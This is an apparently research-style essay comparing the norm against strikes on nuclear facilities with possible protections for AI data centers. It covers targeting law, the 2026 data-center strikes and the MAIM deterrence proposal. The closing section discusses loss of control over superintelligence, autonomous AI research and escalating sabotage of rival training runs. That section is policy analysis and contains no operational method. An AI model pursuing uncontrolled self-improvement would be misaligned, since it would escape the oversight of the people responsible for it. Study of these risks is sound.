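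Western governments reacted very differently than they had in 1981. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing "the dirty work for all of us". NATO's secretary-general did not think the American strikes broke international law. According to Castelli, roughly half of European Union members endorsed Israel's claim of self-defense, and the rest questioned whether the attacks were legal. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) makes the legal case against the strikes and calls them a dangerous precedent for safeguarded sites.

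The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and said they were targeting its leadership and military infrastructure. *Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (Mukhatzhanova, 2026) reports that strikes in March hit Natanz again, along with a plant near Arak that makes heavy water, which some reactors need. Natanz was still formally under safeguards, but no inspector had been inside since June 2025. South Asian Voices (2026) reports that Iran retaliated by firing at Israel's nuclear research center near Dimona, which is not under comprehensive safeguards, and hit a place eight miles away.

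Iran puts the total at 17 waves of attacks on its safeguarded facilities over the two years, according to the *Iran Statement at the Special Session of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) from its mission to the UN in Vienna. The statement does not list the waves or define "wave".

### Working power stations, 2022 to 2026

Iraq had bombed Bushehr while it was under construction, but by 2026 the site had a working reactor. Russia had completed the reactor, which had supplied the grid since 2011, and was building two more. The strikes of June 2025 did not hit the site. On the evening of 17 March 2026, a projectile destroyed a structure 350 meters from the working reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. The IAEA did not identify the weapon or the attacker. It reported no injuries, though Iran later said that the strike had caused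 casualties. In a fourth incident, on 4 April, a fragment killed a guard and a building on the site was damaged, as UN News (2026) reported. Two days later the IAEA confirmed from satellite images that one strike had landed 75 meters from the site's perimeter, according to Reuters (2026). None of these incidents damaged the reactor.

Iran also accuses American officials of publicly threatening its nuclear power plants. *Two distinct reasons striking Iran's power plants is lawful* (2026) describes a broader threat. In March, Trump warned that the United States would strike Iran's power plants if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed, then postponed any strikes for five days. Those plants include the Bushehr nuclear plant, but the reported warning did not single it out.

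On 17 May a drone hit electrical equipment at the Barakah power station in the United Arab Emirates, and one of its reactors had to run on emergency diesel power. The Emirates said the drone had come from Iraq. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that a direct hit on such a plant could cause a "very high release of radioactivity", and that cutting its power lines could make a meltdown more likely (World Nuclear News, *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants*). An attacker can therefore cause the disaster that Article 56 is meant to prevent without hitting the reactor building.

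Russia seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022 and still occupied it four years later. Mukhatzhanova also lists attacks on substations that serve other Ukrainian nuclear plants. All of these plants are civilian and safeguarded. The hazard they pose has not kept armies away, though so far it may have kept the fighting from breaching a reactor.

### Which explanation fits the record?

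The table sets out the cases in which an attacker hit a nuclear site, and adds the near misses at Bushehr.

| Site and attacker | Type | Safeguarded? | Operating? | International response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak 1980, Iran | Research reactor | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Osirak 1981, Israel | Research reactor | Yes | No | Unanimous condemnation, light penalties |
| Bushehr 1984–87, Iraq | Power reactors | Yes, but with no fuel to inspect | No | No direct condemnation |
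| Tuwaitha 1991, United States | Research reactors | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Al-Kibar 2007, Israel | Suspected plutonium reactor | No | No | Little; Syria later reported |
| Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan 2025, Israel and United States | Enrichment and conversion | Yes | Yes | Divided |
| Natanz 2026, Israel and United States | Enrichment | Formally, without inspections | Badly damaged in 2025 | Divided |
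| Near Bushehr 2026, attacker not named by the IAEA | Power reactor | Yes | Yes | Protests from the IAEA and Russia |

Safeguards explain very little about which sites attackers hit. All but one of the sites in the table were under safeguards. RUSI concludes that letting the IAEA monitor Iran's program did little to reduce the risk of attack, and worries that other governments will now see inspection as giving an enemy a list of targets.

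Civilian purpose has not reliably protected nuclear sites either. Bushehr had a civilian purpose both in 1985, when Iraq bombed the power project, and in 2025, when Israel left the power station alone. At the other sites, the attacker and the owner disagreed about the site's purpose, and a rule that protects peaceful sites cannot restrain an attacker that has already decided a site is not peaceful.

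The owner's record of compliance mostly affects how other governments react after an attack. Iraq appeared to be in good standing when Israel bombed it in 1981, and the world condemned Israel. Iran had a long history of unanswered questions when it was attacked in 2025, and Mukhatzhanova finds that this history softened many governments' reactions. But compliance doesn't fully explain how governments react. Nobody had found Iran in breach in the 1980s, yet it got no support over the attacks on Bushehr, because governments cared more about the wider war and had little sympathy for Tehran.

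Radiation hazard best fits the record of which sites have been attacked and which have been spared. Attackers have hit unfinished reactors, which have almost nothing to release, and enrichment plants, whose danger is mainly chemical. They have not hit the cores of large working reactors. Tuwaitha is a partial exception, but its larger reactor produced 5 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 at Bushehr. In June 2025, Israel struck an unfinished research reactor near Arak that held no nuclear material, but it did not strike Bushehr, which had the same owner and the same inspectors.

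Iran's enrichment plants are the strongest evidence that formal status was not the source of restraint. Natanz and Fordow had the same status as the Bushehr power station, since Iran had declared all three and inspectors visited them, but the attackers' first choice of target was the enrichment plants, not the power station.

However, the enrichment plants also differed from Bushehr in that they were what Israel and the United States feared. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, which Russia has agreed to take back after use, so destroying it would have done little to delay a bomb. Hundreds of Russians also worked there. Even an attacker unconcerned about radiation could have spared Bushehr for either reason.

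Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil, which are not in the table, all run safeguarded enrichment plants that pose no more of a radiation hazard than Natanz, and nobody has bombed them. A low hazard does not lead to an attack unless some government also fears the owner. Statistical evidence also links attacks to fear. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter them.

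The most plausible account is that a state considers an attack because it fears the owner's nuclear program, then rules out some targets because striking them could cause a radiation disaster. Safeguards can help if they reduce that fear, but they add little once a government has stopped believing them. This makes a non-attack norm for AI facilities less promising, because a data center holds nothing like a reactor core. Its protection would have to come from the attacker's lack of fear or from concern for the civilians who depend on it.

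### What so few cases can show

Attacks on nuclear sites are rare, and these cases are not independent. Iran or Iraq owned the site in all but one. Israel or the United States carried out most of the attacks, and each government had studied the earlier ones. Fuhrmann and Kreps have a larger sample because they include attacks that states considered but did not carry out, but their data end before the strikes on al-Kibar and Iran.

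Safeguarded civilian sites have been attacked, so the status does not guarantee protection. How much it lowers the risk is unknown, because governments' decisions not to attack after inspectors reassured them rarely become public. Natanz was under inspection for more than two decades before anyone bombed it, although saboteurs damaged it several times, once with the Stuxnet computer worm. Inspections may have helped delay the bombing, but so may the plant's depth, Iran's missiles and several rounds of diplomacy.

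There is even less evidence about working power reactors. Nobody outside the attacking forces knows whether the strike 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor hit the building it was aimed at or missed its target.

### How states responded after June 2025

Iran first sought a formal condemnation of the June attacks at the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025. It submitted a draft resolution with Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* (2025). The draft called the attacks a "clear violation of international law" and said that all states must refrain from attacking peaceful nuclear facilities in other countries.

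The conference never voted on the draft, because Iran withdrew it at the last minute and deferred it for a year. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that the United States had lobbied hard against it and had threatened to cut its funding for the agency if the resolution passed, especially if it led to limits on Israel's rights as a member. Iran Daily's *World's inaction on anti-Iran strikes leads to normalization of aggression* carries a similar account from Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, who said that many governments felt threatened and that some asked for a delay because they would otherwise have had to abstain against their real views. This may well be true, but a sponsor that expected a poor result would say the same. Without a vote, nobody can tell how much support the draft had. The same conference did adopt a resolution on Zaporizhzhia, as Nuclear Engineering International's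 *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* (2025) notes. The United States abstained on it.

The next test came at the NPT review conference in New York in April and May 2026. These conferences work by consensus, and the previous two had failed to reach it. An early draft condemned the attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities. The final draft dropped that condemnation but kept a line saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, cite diplomats who said that the United States insisted on keeping that line, while Iran rejected it and objected to the missing condemnation. The conference president did not put the text forward.

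General wording on attacks and threats against peaceful nuclear facilities caused much less trouble. It stayed in the final draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the American delegate said his government had been ready to accept that draft. The United States could therefore accept a general statement about peaceful sites as long as nobody applied it to Natanz. In the same speech, the delegate explained the difference by saying that Iran had enriched uranium "to levels with no civilian purpose".

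In September 2026 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The referral rested on a June 2025 finding of non-compliance. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates that finding to June 2026, when the Board restated it.) The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and 13 other states cosponsored it. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four proposing states argue that the Board had put off a mandatory report for over a year, and that Iran had responded by giving inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period.

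Najafi replied that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". That argument is partly convincing for collapsed tunnels and halls, but it does not explain why Iran also kept inspectors out of undamaged sites or declined to account for its enriched uranium. Even so, the strikes that ended inspections have left Iran facing the Security Council, which has not formally censured the attackers. The Council is unlikely to act against Iran either, since Russia and China can veto any measure.

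The General Conference met again a few days later. On 18 September, RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) reported a statement by Russia's mission that the conference had agreed none of its five traditional resolutions, which guide the agency's work on peaceful uses, safeguards, safety, security and technical cooperation. On the same day, Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reported, citing Egypt's foreign ministry, that the conference had adopted a resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East. Both reports can be right, because Egypt's resolution is separate from the five. Iran used the meeting to demand a "zero-tolerance policy" on attacks, according to *Iran calls for 'zero-tolerance' policy on attacks against nuclear facilities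 at IAEA* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. None of the three reports mentions a vote on the draft that Iran had deferred from 2025.

### Has the norm collapsed?

On one reading, the norm no longer exists for fuel-cycle sites, the plants that make nuclear fuel or process it after use. Two states bombed declared enrichment plants, bombed one of them again nine months later, and lost nothing diplomatically that they seemed to value. Several Western leaders approved. The governments with the most influence over such a norm now have their own attacks to defend, and this affects how they vote on attacks by others. After years of Western pressure on Russia over Ukraine's nuclear plants, the United States voted in March 2026 against a Board resolution on the nuclear risks of attacks on Ukraine's power grid, as Mukhatzhanova records.

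On the other reading, states have broken the norm but still take account of it. *The fraying norm keeping nuclear reactors off–limits* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the norm as a real but always imperfect achievement that is now weakening. Grossi still told the Board in June 2026 that an attack on any nuclear facility was "taboo" (IAEA, 2026). More significantly, the attackers do not claim a general right to bomb nuclear sites. Israel said it was stopping a bomb, and the American delegate in New York argued that Iran's enrichment had no civilian use. Governments do not usually explain why a rule does not apply to them unless they expect others to believe in it.

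The sparing of Bushehr supports this second reading less than it seems to, because even without a norm, a government would have reason to avoid spreading radiation across the Gulf, where American allies live and American forces are based. The justifications are better evidence, but they also show how little the norm now restrains an attacker. If a state may decide for itself that an enrichment plant is not peaceful, the norm only requires it to give a reason for attacking. The first reading is closer to the truth for the enrichment plants of a country suspected of wanting a bomb. The second still holds for working power stations, though less securely than before 2022.

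RUSI suggests giving safeguarded facilities special protection in international law, so that governments would get a definite benefit from cooperating with inspectors. It acknowledges that states would then lose the option of using force against an imminent nuclear threat. The United States and Israel have just shown that they value that option highly.

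## When may a data center be attacked, and what happened in 2026?

During a war, a state may attack a data center only if that particular site is a military objective. This includes a center that runs an army's targeting software but not one that serves only banks and shops. The hardest case is a cluster training a model that an army might use later. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck commercial data centers in four countries, and none of their reported reasons depended on whether a site trained AI models.

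### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions that an object must meet to be a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol, and the same definition binds Iran, Israel and the United States as customary law.

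Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, apply the definition to data centers in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). An object can contribute to military action in four ways:

- **Nature:** The object is military in itself, like a tank or a barracks. Alcala and Nasu think the halls and cooling systems of a data center rarely qualify in this way unless they are an integral part of military infrastructure.
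- **Location:** The place matters to the fighting, like a mountain pass. A data center on a military base might qualify.
- **Use:** This is what the object does now. A center that processes drone footage for an army qualifies by use.
- **Purpose:** This is what someone intends the object to do later. A hall that a company is fitting out for an army can qualify by purpose while it is still empty.

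Whether a commercial data center may be attacked almost always depends on its use and purpose. Just Security's analysis of Iran's strikes on Amazon calls the threshold for an effective contribution to military action relatively low. A data center meets it by storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI, but not if it holds only personnel files on park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers.

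Authorities differ on how close the contribution must be to the fighting. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says it need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association requires a "proximate nexus". The difference matters most for businesses that help an enemy by earning money. The manual counts industries that support or sustain a war as contributing, and gives power stations and oil refineries as examples. An ICRC commentary excludes contributions that merely sustain the economy behind the fighting. Davit Khachatryan's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026), about Ukrainian strikes on the warehouses of Russia's largest online retailer, sets out this dispute. A government that applied the Pentagon's view to computing could argue that a purely commercial AI center is a target because the enemy's economy depends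 on it.

Under the second part of the test, the gain need not be immediate, but it cannot be only potential or speculative. It must also be military. According to Khachatryan's summary, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt 2026) rejects economic, financial and psychological advantage, as well as the general aim of pressing an enemy to give up.

Cloud providers keep copies of data at several sites, which makes it harder to judge whether destroying one copy gives the attacker a definite advantage. According to Just Security, it still does, though a smaller one. Alcala and Nasu think it may not. They also think a very powerful computer, however valuable, may not qualify as a target if the enemy has several alternatives. If an army spreads its AI work across many data centers, each becomes harder to justify as a target under Alcala and Nasu's view, while all of them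 become targets under Just Security's.

### When the attacker is unsure

An attacker can seldom see what a data center's servers are doing. If an attacker doubts whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, Article 52(3) of the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

The United States long rejected this presumption. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Pentagon complained that the presumption shifted the burden of establishing an object's use from the defender to the attacker. From 2015, its Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The Pentagon reversed that position in July 2023, and the manual now tells commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, Israel has accepted a narrower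 version, which applies only if the commander considers the doubt significant.

Even under the presumption, a commander doesn't need to be certain before attacking. Just Security describes doubt as a matter of degree, to be weighed against what the attack would achieve and how many civilians it would harm if the commander is wrong. The presumption is also worded for doubt about an object's present use, so it helps less with forecasts, such as whether an army will adopt a model that does not yet exist.

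### One military tenant

Data centers are often called "dual-use", but the term has no legal effect. Suppose one of a building's hundred customers is an army unit that analyzes drone video there. If that work meets both parts of the test, the building is a military objective, regardless of the other 99 customers. According to the International Law Association's study group, the prevailing view is that "the entire object becomes a lawful target".

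The civilian customers matter only at the next stage, proportionality. An attacker must not launch a strike if it expects the incidental deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. Just Security identifies two views on how to do this for a shared building:

- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a military objective in its entirety. In the example, damage to the other 99 customers' servers would not count at all.
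- The ICRC and many others count the civilian parts. The attacker would have to weigh the loss of those servers, and consider less destructive means, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the army unit.

On either view, the attacker must count harm to people inside and near the building and foreseeable physical harm farther away. If a hospital loses a service that patients need to stay alive, their deaths count. Inconvenience does not count, so losing access to bank accounts matters only if it leads to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function counts by itself, or whether destroyed data counts as a damaged object.

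These rules therefore give little weight to most of what civilians use data centers for. Even an outage that stops payments, taxis and court hearings for millions of people carries almost no weight if nobody is hurt. Injuries do count, but the attacker may be unable to foresee them because cloud providers rarely reveal which services run in which building.

In *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (2025), the law professors Oona Hathaway and Mara Revkin and the journalist Azmat Khan argue that armed forces increasingly treat objects with civilian functions as targets. Part of their evidence comes from US military records of civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State group. They also argue that attackers give too little weight to an object's civilian functions after labeling it dual-use.

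The lawyers Alcala and Nasu defend the binary test. They call the idea of dual-use objects misleading because the law recognizes only military objectives and civilian objects. They also argue that attacks on oil refineries and similar infrastructure are not new, since states have long regarded such sites as legitimate targets. A third category for dual-use objects could let an army shelter its computing behind civilian customers.

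Both accounts can be partly right. The legal test may be old, but cloud computing has put far more civilian data and services in the same buildings as military work. A data center that serves an army can also hold a country's payment records and court files, which a refinery supplying an army in 1944 did not. The case for reform is strongest at the proportionality stage, where governments could adopt the ICRC's view without giving up the binary test.

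### Three kinds of data center

A commercial inference center with no military customer is a civilian object, even if its owner sells computing to an army elsewhere. According to Just Security, the company's contracts do not determine a site's status. A center is a military target only if that particular site serves the military or is certain to. Amazon's share of a Pentagon cloud contract, won in December 2022, therefore does not make every Amazon building a target.

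Khachatryan makes the same point about Wildberries, the Russian retailer. The law applies to individual objects, so an attacker has to assess each warehouse separately and cannot treat the whole company as a target. Evidence about some of the company's buildings can support an inference about another, but the more buildings it has, the more evidence the attacker needs.

The center has less legal protection if an army plans to use it. Alcala and Nasu say that a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show the enemy's intention, even before any military work has begun. On their view, a center could become a lawful target on the day its owner signs the contract.

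An inference center that hosts military workloads is a military objective if those workloads help the enemy fight and stopping them would bring a definite advantage. The function of the military work matters more than the amount, so a small share of the chips may be enough to make the center a military objective if they are used to select targets, while a large payroll system may not be.

Armed forces have a practical reason to use inference centers near the fighting. Some operations cannot wait for data to travel to a distant site, so armies try to bring computing closer to where they need it. For this reason, according to Just Security, any military use of Amazon's Gulf centers was more likely to involve running AI than storing data. Delays matter less in training, since nobody in the field is waiting for each result.

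The frontier training cluster is the hardest case. If it is training or updating a model for an army, it contributes to military action as a weapons factory does. If it trained such a model in the past but no longer does military work, it does not qualify as a military objective, because destroying it would not affect the model already in service. A cluster training a general-purpose model for commercial release, which an army might later adopt, falls between these cases. Its status depends on how far in the future a military use can be and still count under the purpose limb.

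Khachatryan reads this part of the test narrowly. The evidence must allow a reasonable commander to conclude that the object will be put to military use, and speculation, worst-case assumptions and mere capacity are not enough. Khachatryan gives the example of a warehouse full of electronics that a soldier might one day order. If that made the warehouse a target, every shop that sold useful equipment would be one too. Under Just Security's similar standard, the Amazon centers would be civilian unless the enemy was using them for military purposes or would almost certainly do so.

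Alcala and Nasu read it more broadly. They find that states have treated some civilian infrastructure as targetable because of its design or its "latent military potential". On their reading, a data center may be a lawful target even when no military force is using it, and exceptionally powerful computers may qualify because they could provide an alternative source of computing for battlefield simulations. They mention El Capitan, the supercomputer on which the United States simulates nuclear weapons, but it offers limited support for their reading because it already belongs to a weapons program.

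Suppose a company is three months from finishing a model in the middle of a war, and the army already uses its previous model under a contract that covers new versions. The contract would be evidence of future military use, even on the narrow reading. Without it, the attacker could point only to the model's likely usefulness, which the narrow reading excludes. On the broad reading, the cluster's computing power might be enough even without the contract.

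The narrow reading is more convincing. "Purpose" refers to what someone intends to do with an object, while almost any large computer has military potential. Even Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that such sites are targets, and they require that an attack offer a definite advantage in the actual war. An attacker would therefore have to explain how destroying the cluster now would affect fighting that is likely to continue after the model is ready.

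Under the law of war, an attack on an inference center working for an army is usually easier to justify than an attack on a commercial training cluster. A norm that protected inference but not frontier training would reverse this order, so it would need a justification other than the targeting rules.

### A strike in peacetime

The test in Article 52(2) depends on an object's contribution to military action, and before a war there is no such action. The legality of bombing a rival's training cluster in peacetime therefore depends mainly on whether the UN Charter allows the attacker to use force at all. This is true even if an army owns and runs the cluster.

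Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack. But a model still in training is at least two steps from being used in an attack, since its owner would have to finish it and then decide to use it against another state.

The Security Council judged Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak under the UN Charter. Proposals to strike AI projects before they succeed also raise the question of whether the Charter permits such an attack. But the attacks of 2026 all took place during wars, so lawyers have mostly assessed them under the targeting rules.

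### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterwards, a strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, apparently because a drone landed nearby. Just Security could not establish whether that drone was aimed at the data center or at something else.

The strikes caused fires and power cuts, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centers there were still disrupted 11 days later. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore customer data stored at two of the damaged sites and nowhere else. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare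 a Global Risk*.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. As a legal justification, this is backwards, because an attacker must identify a military objective before striking. According to Just Security, Iran more likely attacked because the United States or another enemy might have been using the centers.

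That suspicion had some basis. American forces rely on Amazon's cloud, and they reportedly still used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during the campaign against Iran. Just Security presumes that this work ran in Amazon data centers. But no public evidence shows that any of it ran in the Gulf, and American rules on where military data may be stored make that less likely for sensitive material. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the centers were neither serving military purposes nor almost certain to do so in the future. It does not say whether this was so, because too little is known. Iran's decision to attack without knowing is harder to excuse, because when in doubt it should have presumed that the centers were civilian.

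Strikes also reportedly hit data centers in Tehran during the same war. If the reports are accurate, Iran was not the only party to attack data centers.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia's Defense Ministry said on 11 September 2026 that data centers were among its targets in the previous night's attacks, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Six days later the ministry said it had hit Ukraine's largest, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes Ukraine's largest military data center* (2026). It claimed that servers there processed, stored and transferred data for military purposes, including intelligence.

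Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes two of the strikes that followed in Kyiv, both on data centers inside office buildings. On 25 September, a strike damaged a Datagroup center, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day, a strike forced a Cosmonova center to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. Some Kyiv residents also lost internet access.

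The Russian defense ministry gave a military reason for each strike. On 26 September it said that the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian army. The next day it said that centers belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar provided Ukrainian troops with high-speed internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026) reports that the ministry called a site struck on 30 September one of the main points for exchanging internet traffic in the Ukrainian army's interest.

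These claims are at least of the right kind, because they concern the current use of particular buildings, and they are partly plausible. *Data centre warfare* (2026), from Aalto University's Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL), notes that Ukrainians reportedly use the internet for some tactical communications. But soldiers also use it to stay in touch with their families, which contributes little to military action, and a network that carries both kinds of traffic also carries civilians' traffic.

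The ministry weakened its case by joking about the strikes. It posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", with the comment "Mandatory!", and said the strikes had forced Ukrainian soldiers into one. To show that it had weighed civilian harm, the ministry would have had to explain each center's military function.

The military advantage may also have been small. Ukraine moved its core government systems to American cloud providers in 2022, and DIESL considers Ukraine's most critical state data relatively insulated. An attacker gains little by destroying a building that no longer holds the important data, though the attack may still disrupt communications.

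### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine replied in October with five strikes in eleven days. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the strikes. Drones hit data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. On 14 October they hit a Sberbank center in Balakovo, and on 18 October a center in St. Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte.

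*Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Yandex said its Sasovo site had "completely halted" and part of its Kaluga site was disabled. The Vladimir site went offline entirely. Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers, but it lost all or part of three within four days. DIESL cites the newspaper Kommersant's estimate that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months.

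Civilians across Russia immediately lost access to banking, online shopping, navigation, ride-hailing and Yandex's virtual assistant Alisa. The outages also affected glucose monitors, and some arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. Taxi and food-delivery apps stopped working in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which are not in the war.

The glucose monitors matter more than the rest for proportionality, because a person with diabetes who loses readings could suffer physical harm, which an attacker has to count if it is foreseeable. Disruptions such as lost taxi rides and postponed hearings normally do not count, however many people they affect.

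President Volodymyr Zelensky gave retaliation as the reason for the strikes. "We always respond in kind," he said on the day of the first strike, noting that Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centers (Hyatt 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). Retaliation is not a legal ground for targeting a civilian object, because Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I, to which Ukraine is a party, bars reprisals against civilian objects. The strikes could still be lawful if the centers were military objectives, but showing this would require evidence of what each one did for the Russian armed forces.

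Public information does not settle whether the Russian military or its suppliers use Yandex. Yandex provides cloud hosting to more than 50,000 businesses, some of which could be military suppliers. But only about 5 percent of the Russian public-sector internet domains that DIESL sampled depend directly on Yandex, and the researchers infer that the state hosts most of its critical systems elsewhere. Their data do not cover the armed forces, so they do not rule out a military tenant.

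The strike on Sberbank's Balakovo site raises a different difficulty. Fortune calls the site a data center and AI hub, while the Council on Foreign Relations says it was still under construction. If so, it could have had little or no military use in October, and Ukraine would have to rely on the purpose limb and show that the center was meant to serve the war. The case would then resemble Osirak, which was attacked for its expected future use.

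The international lawyers Milanovic and Schmitt examine both sides' justifications in *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026). ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, reported their criticism that Ukraine's strikes may have violated the law of war because Kyiv had not shown that the sites served military purposes. The outlet has an obvious interest in this criticism, but the criticism fits the test. It also applies to Russia, to the extent that Moscow asserted a military use without proving it.

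Khachatryan's objection to the Wildberries campaign is also relevant to the strikes on Yandex. Ukraine called the Wildberries warehouse strikes "long-range sanctions", which frames them as measures against a company. Three strikes on Yandex data centers in four days suggest that Ukraine may have chosen the company before it chose the buildings, though it could have had separate intelligence on each site.

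### Did any attacker single out AI training?

None of the reported justifications distinguishes AI training from other computing. Russia cited intelligence and internet access, Iran cited support for its enemies' military and intelligence activities, and Zelensky cited retaliation. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company whose drones hit the Kaluga site, called it Yandex's largest data center and gave its electrical capacity as 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

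The targets are less clear evidence of Ukraine's aim. Ukraine hit the sites that housed all three of Yandex's AI supercomputers, starting with Sasovo, which housed two. CNA headlined its report on the Sberbank strike *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026). Ukraine may therefore have wanted to damage Russian AI. But Sasovo was also a major hub for ordinary services, and Ukraine later struck VKontakte, a social network, so the targets fit an attempt to disrupt daily life in Russia at least as well.

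The strikes hurt Russian AI in either case. Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace under sanctions. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the country's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects little effect on the global AI race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China. None of the sites struck in 2026 is known to have been a frontier training cluster, so the year's attacks are weak evidence of how states would treat one.

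Iran has come closest to threatening such a site. It has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a giant AI campus planned in the Emirates, and in October its security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. That warning covered data centers regardless of what computing they did.

Two of the Yandex sites did both cloud and AI work. Drones that damaged the supercomputers also cut off people's access to taxi and map services. If a rule had protected inference but not training, the two governments would have had to argue about whether Sasovo was an inference site or a training site.

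## Why would states shield inference centers but not frontier training clusters?

Bombing a center that runs AI for customers can hurt hospitals, banks and ordinary users while doing little to stop a rival's next model. A frontier training cluster serves fewer people directly, and a rival may think it is being used to build a decisive advantage. A government that wants to keep the option of attacking training clusters could therefore still gain from a rule that protects inference centers. This argument works well for centers that serve the public today, but it weakens as developers use AIs to do AI research, because the activity that rivals fear most then consists largely of inference.

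### What MAIM threatens, and when

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Either risk, they argue, gives rivals reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

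The proposal's trigger is narrower than training in general. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, name the activity to deter as an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that AIs carry out with full autonomy. This excludes today's AI-assisted research. They fear that research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay by the proposal's authors, has a similar trigger. In its scenario, China is the first to reach the cusp of "recursively-improving superintelligence", and the United States threatens cyberattacks on China's data centers.

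Sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with espionage to find out what the rival is doing. For the steps after that, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the proposal, lists several options. The mildest is to spoil training runs in secret, and the harshest is to put AI facilities out of action by physically damaging them. Suppose American spies learn that a Chinese developer has put thousands of AI agents to work designing its next model. Washington might first demand an inspection. If China refused, American hackers could corrupt the training run, so that weeks of computing produced a worse model. They could later shut down the cooling system, and missile strikes would come last.

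Hendrycks and his co-authors want both sides to know this escalation ladder in advance. The rival is supposed to learn from each step how alarmed its opponents are and how much further they would go. A developer that continued anyway would also have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research even if it was never attacked.

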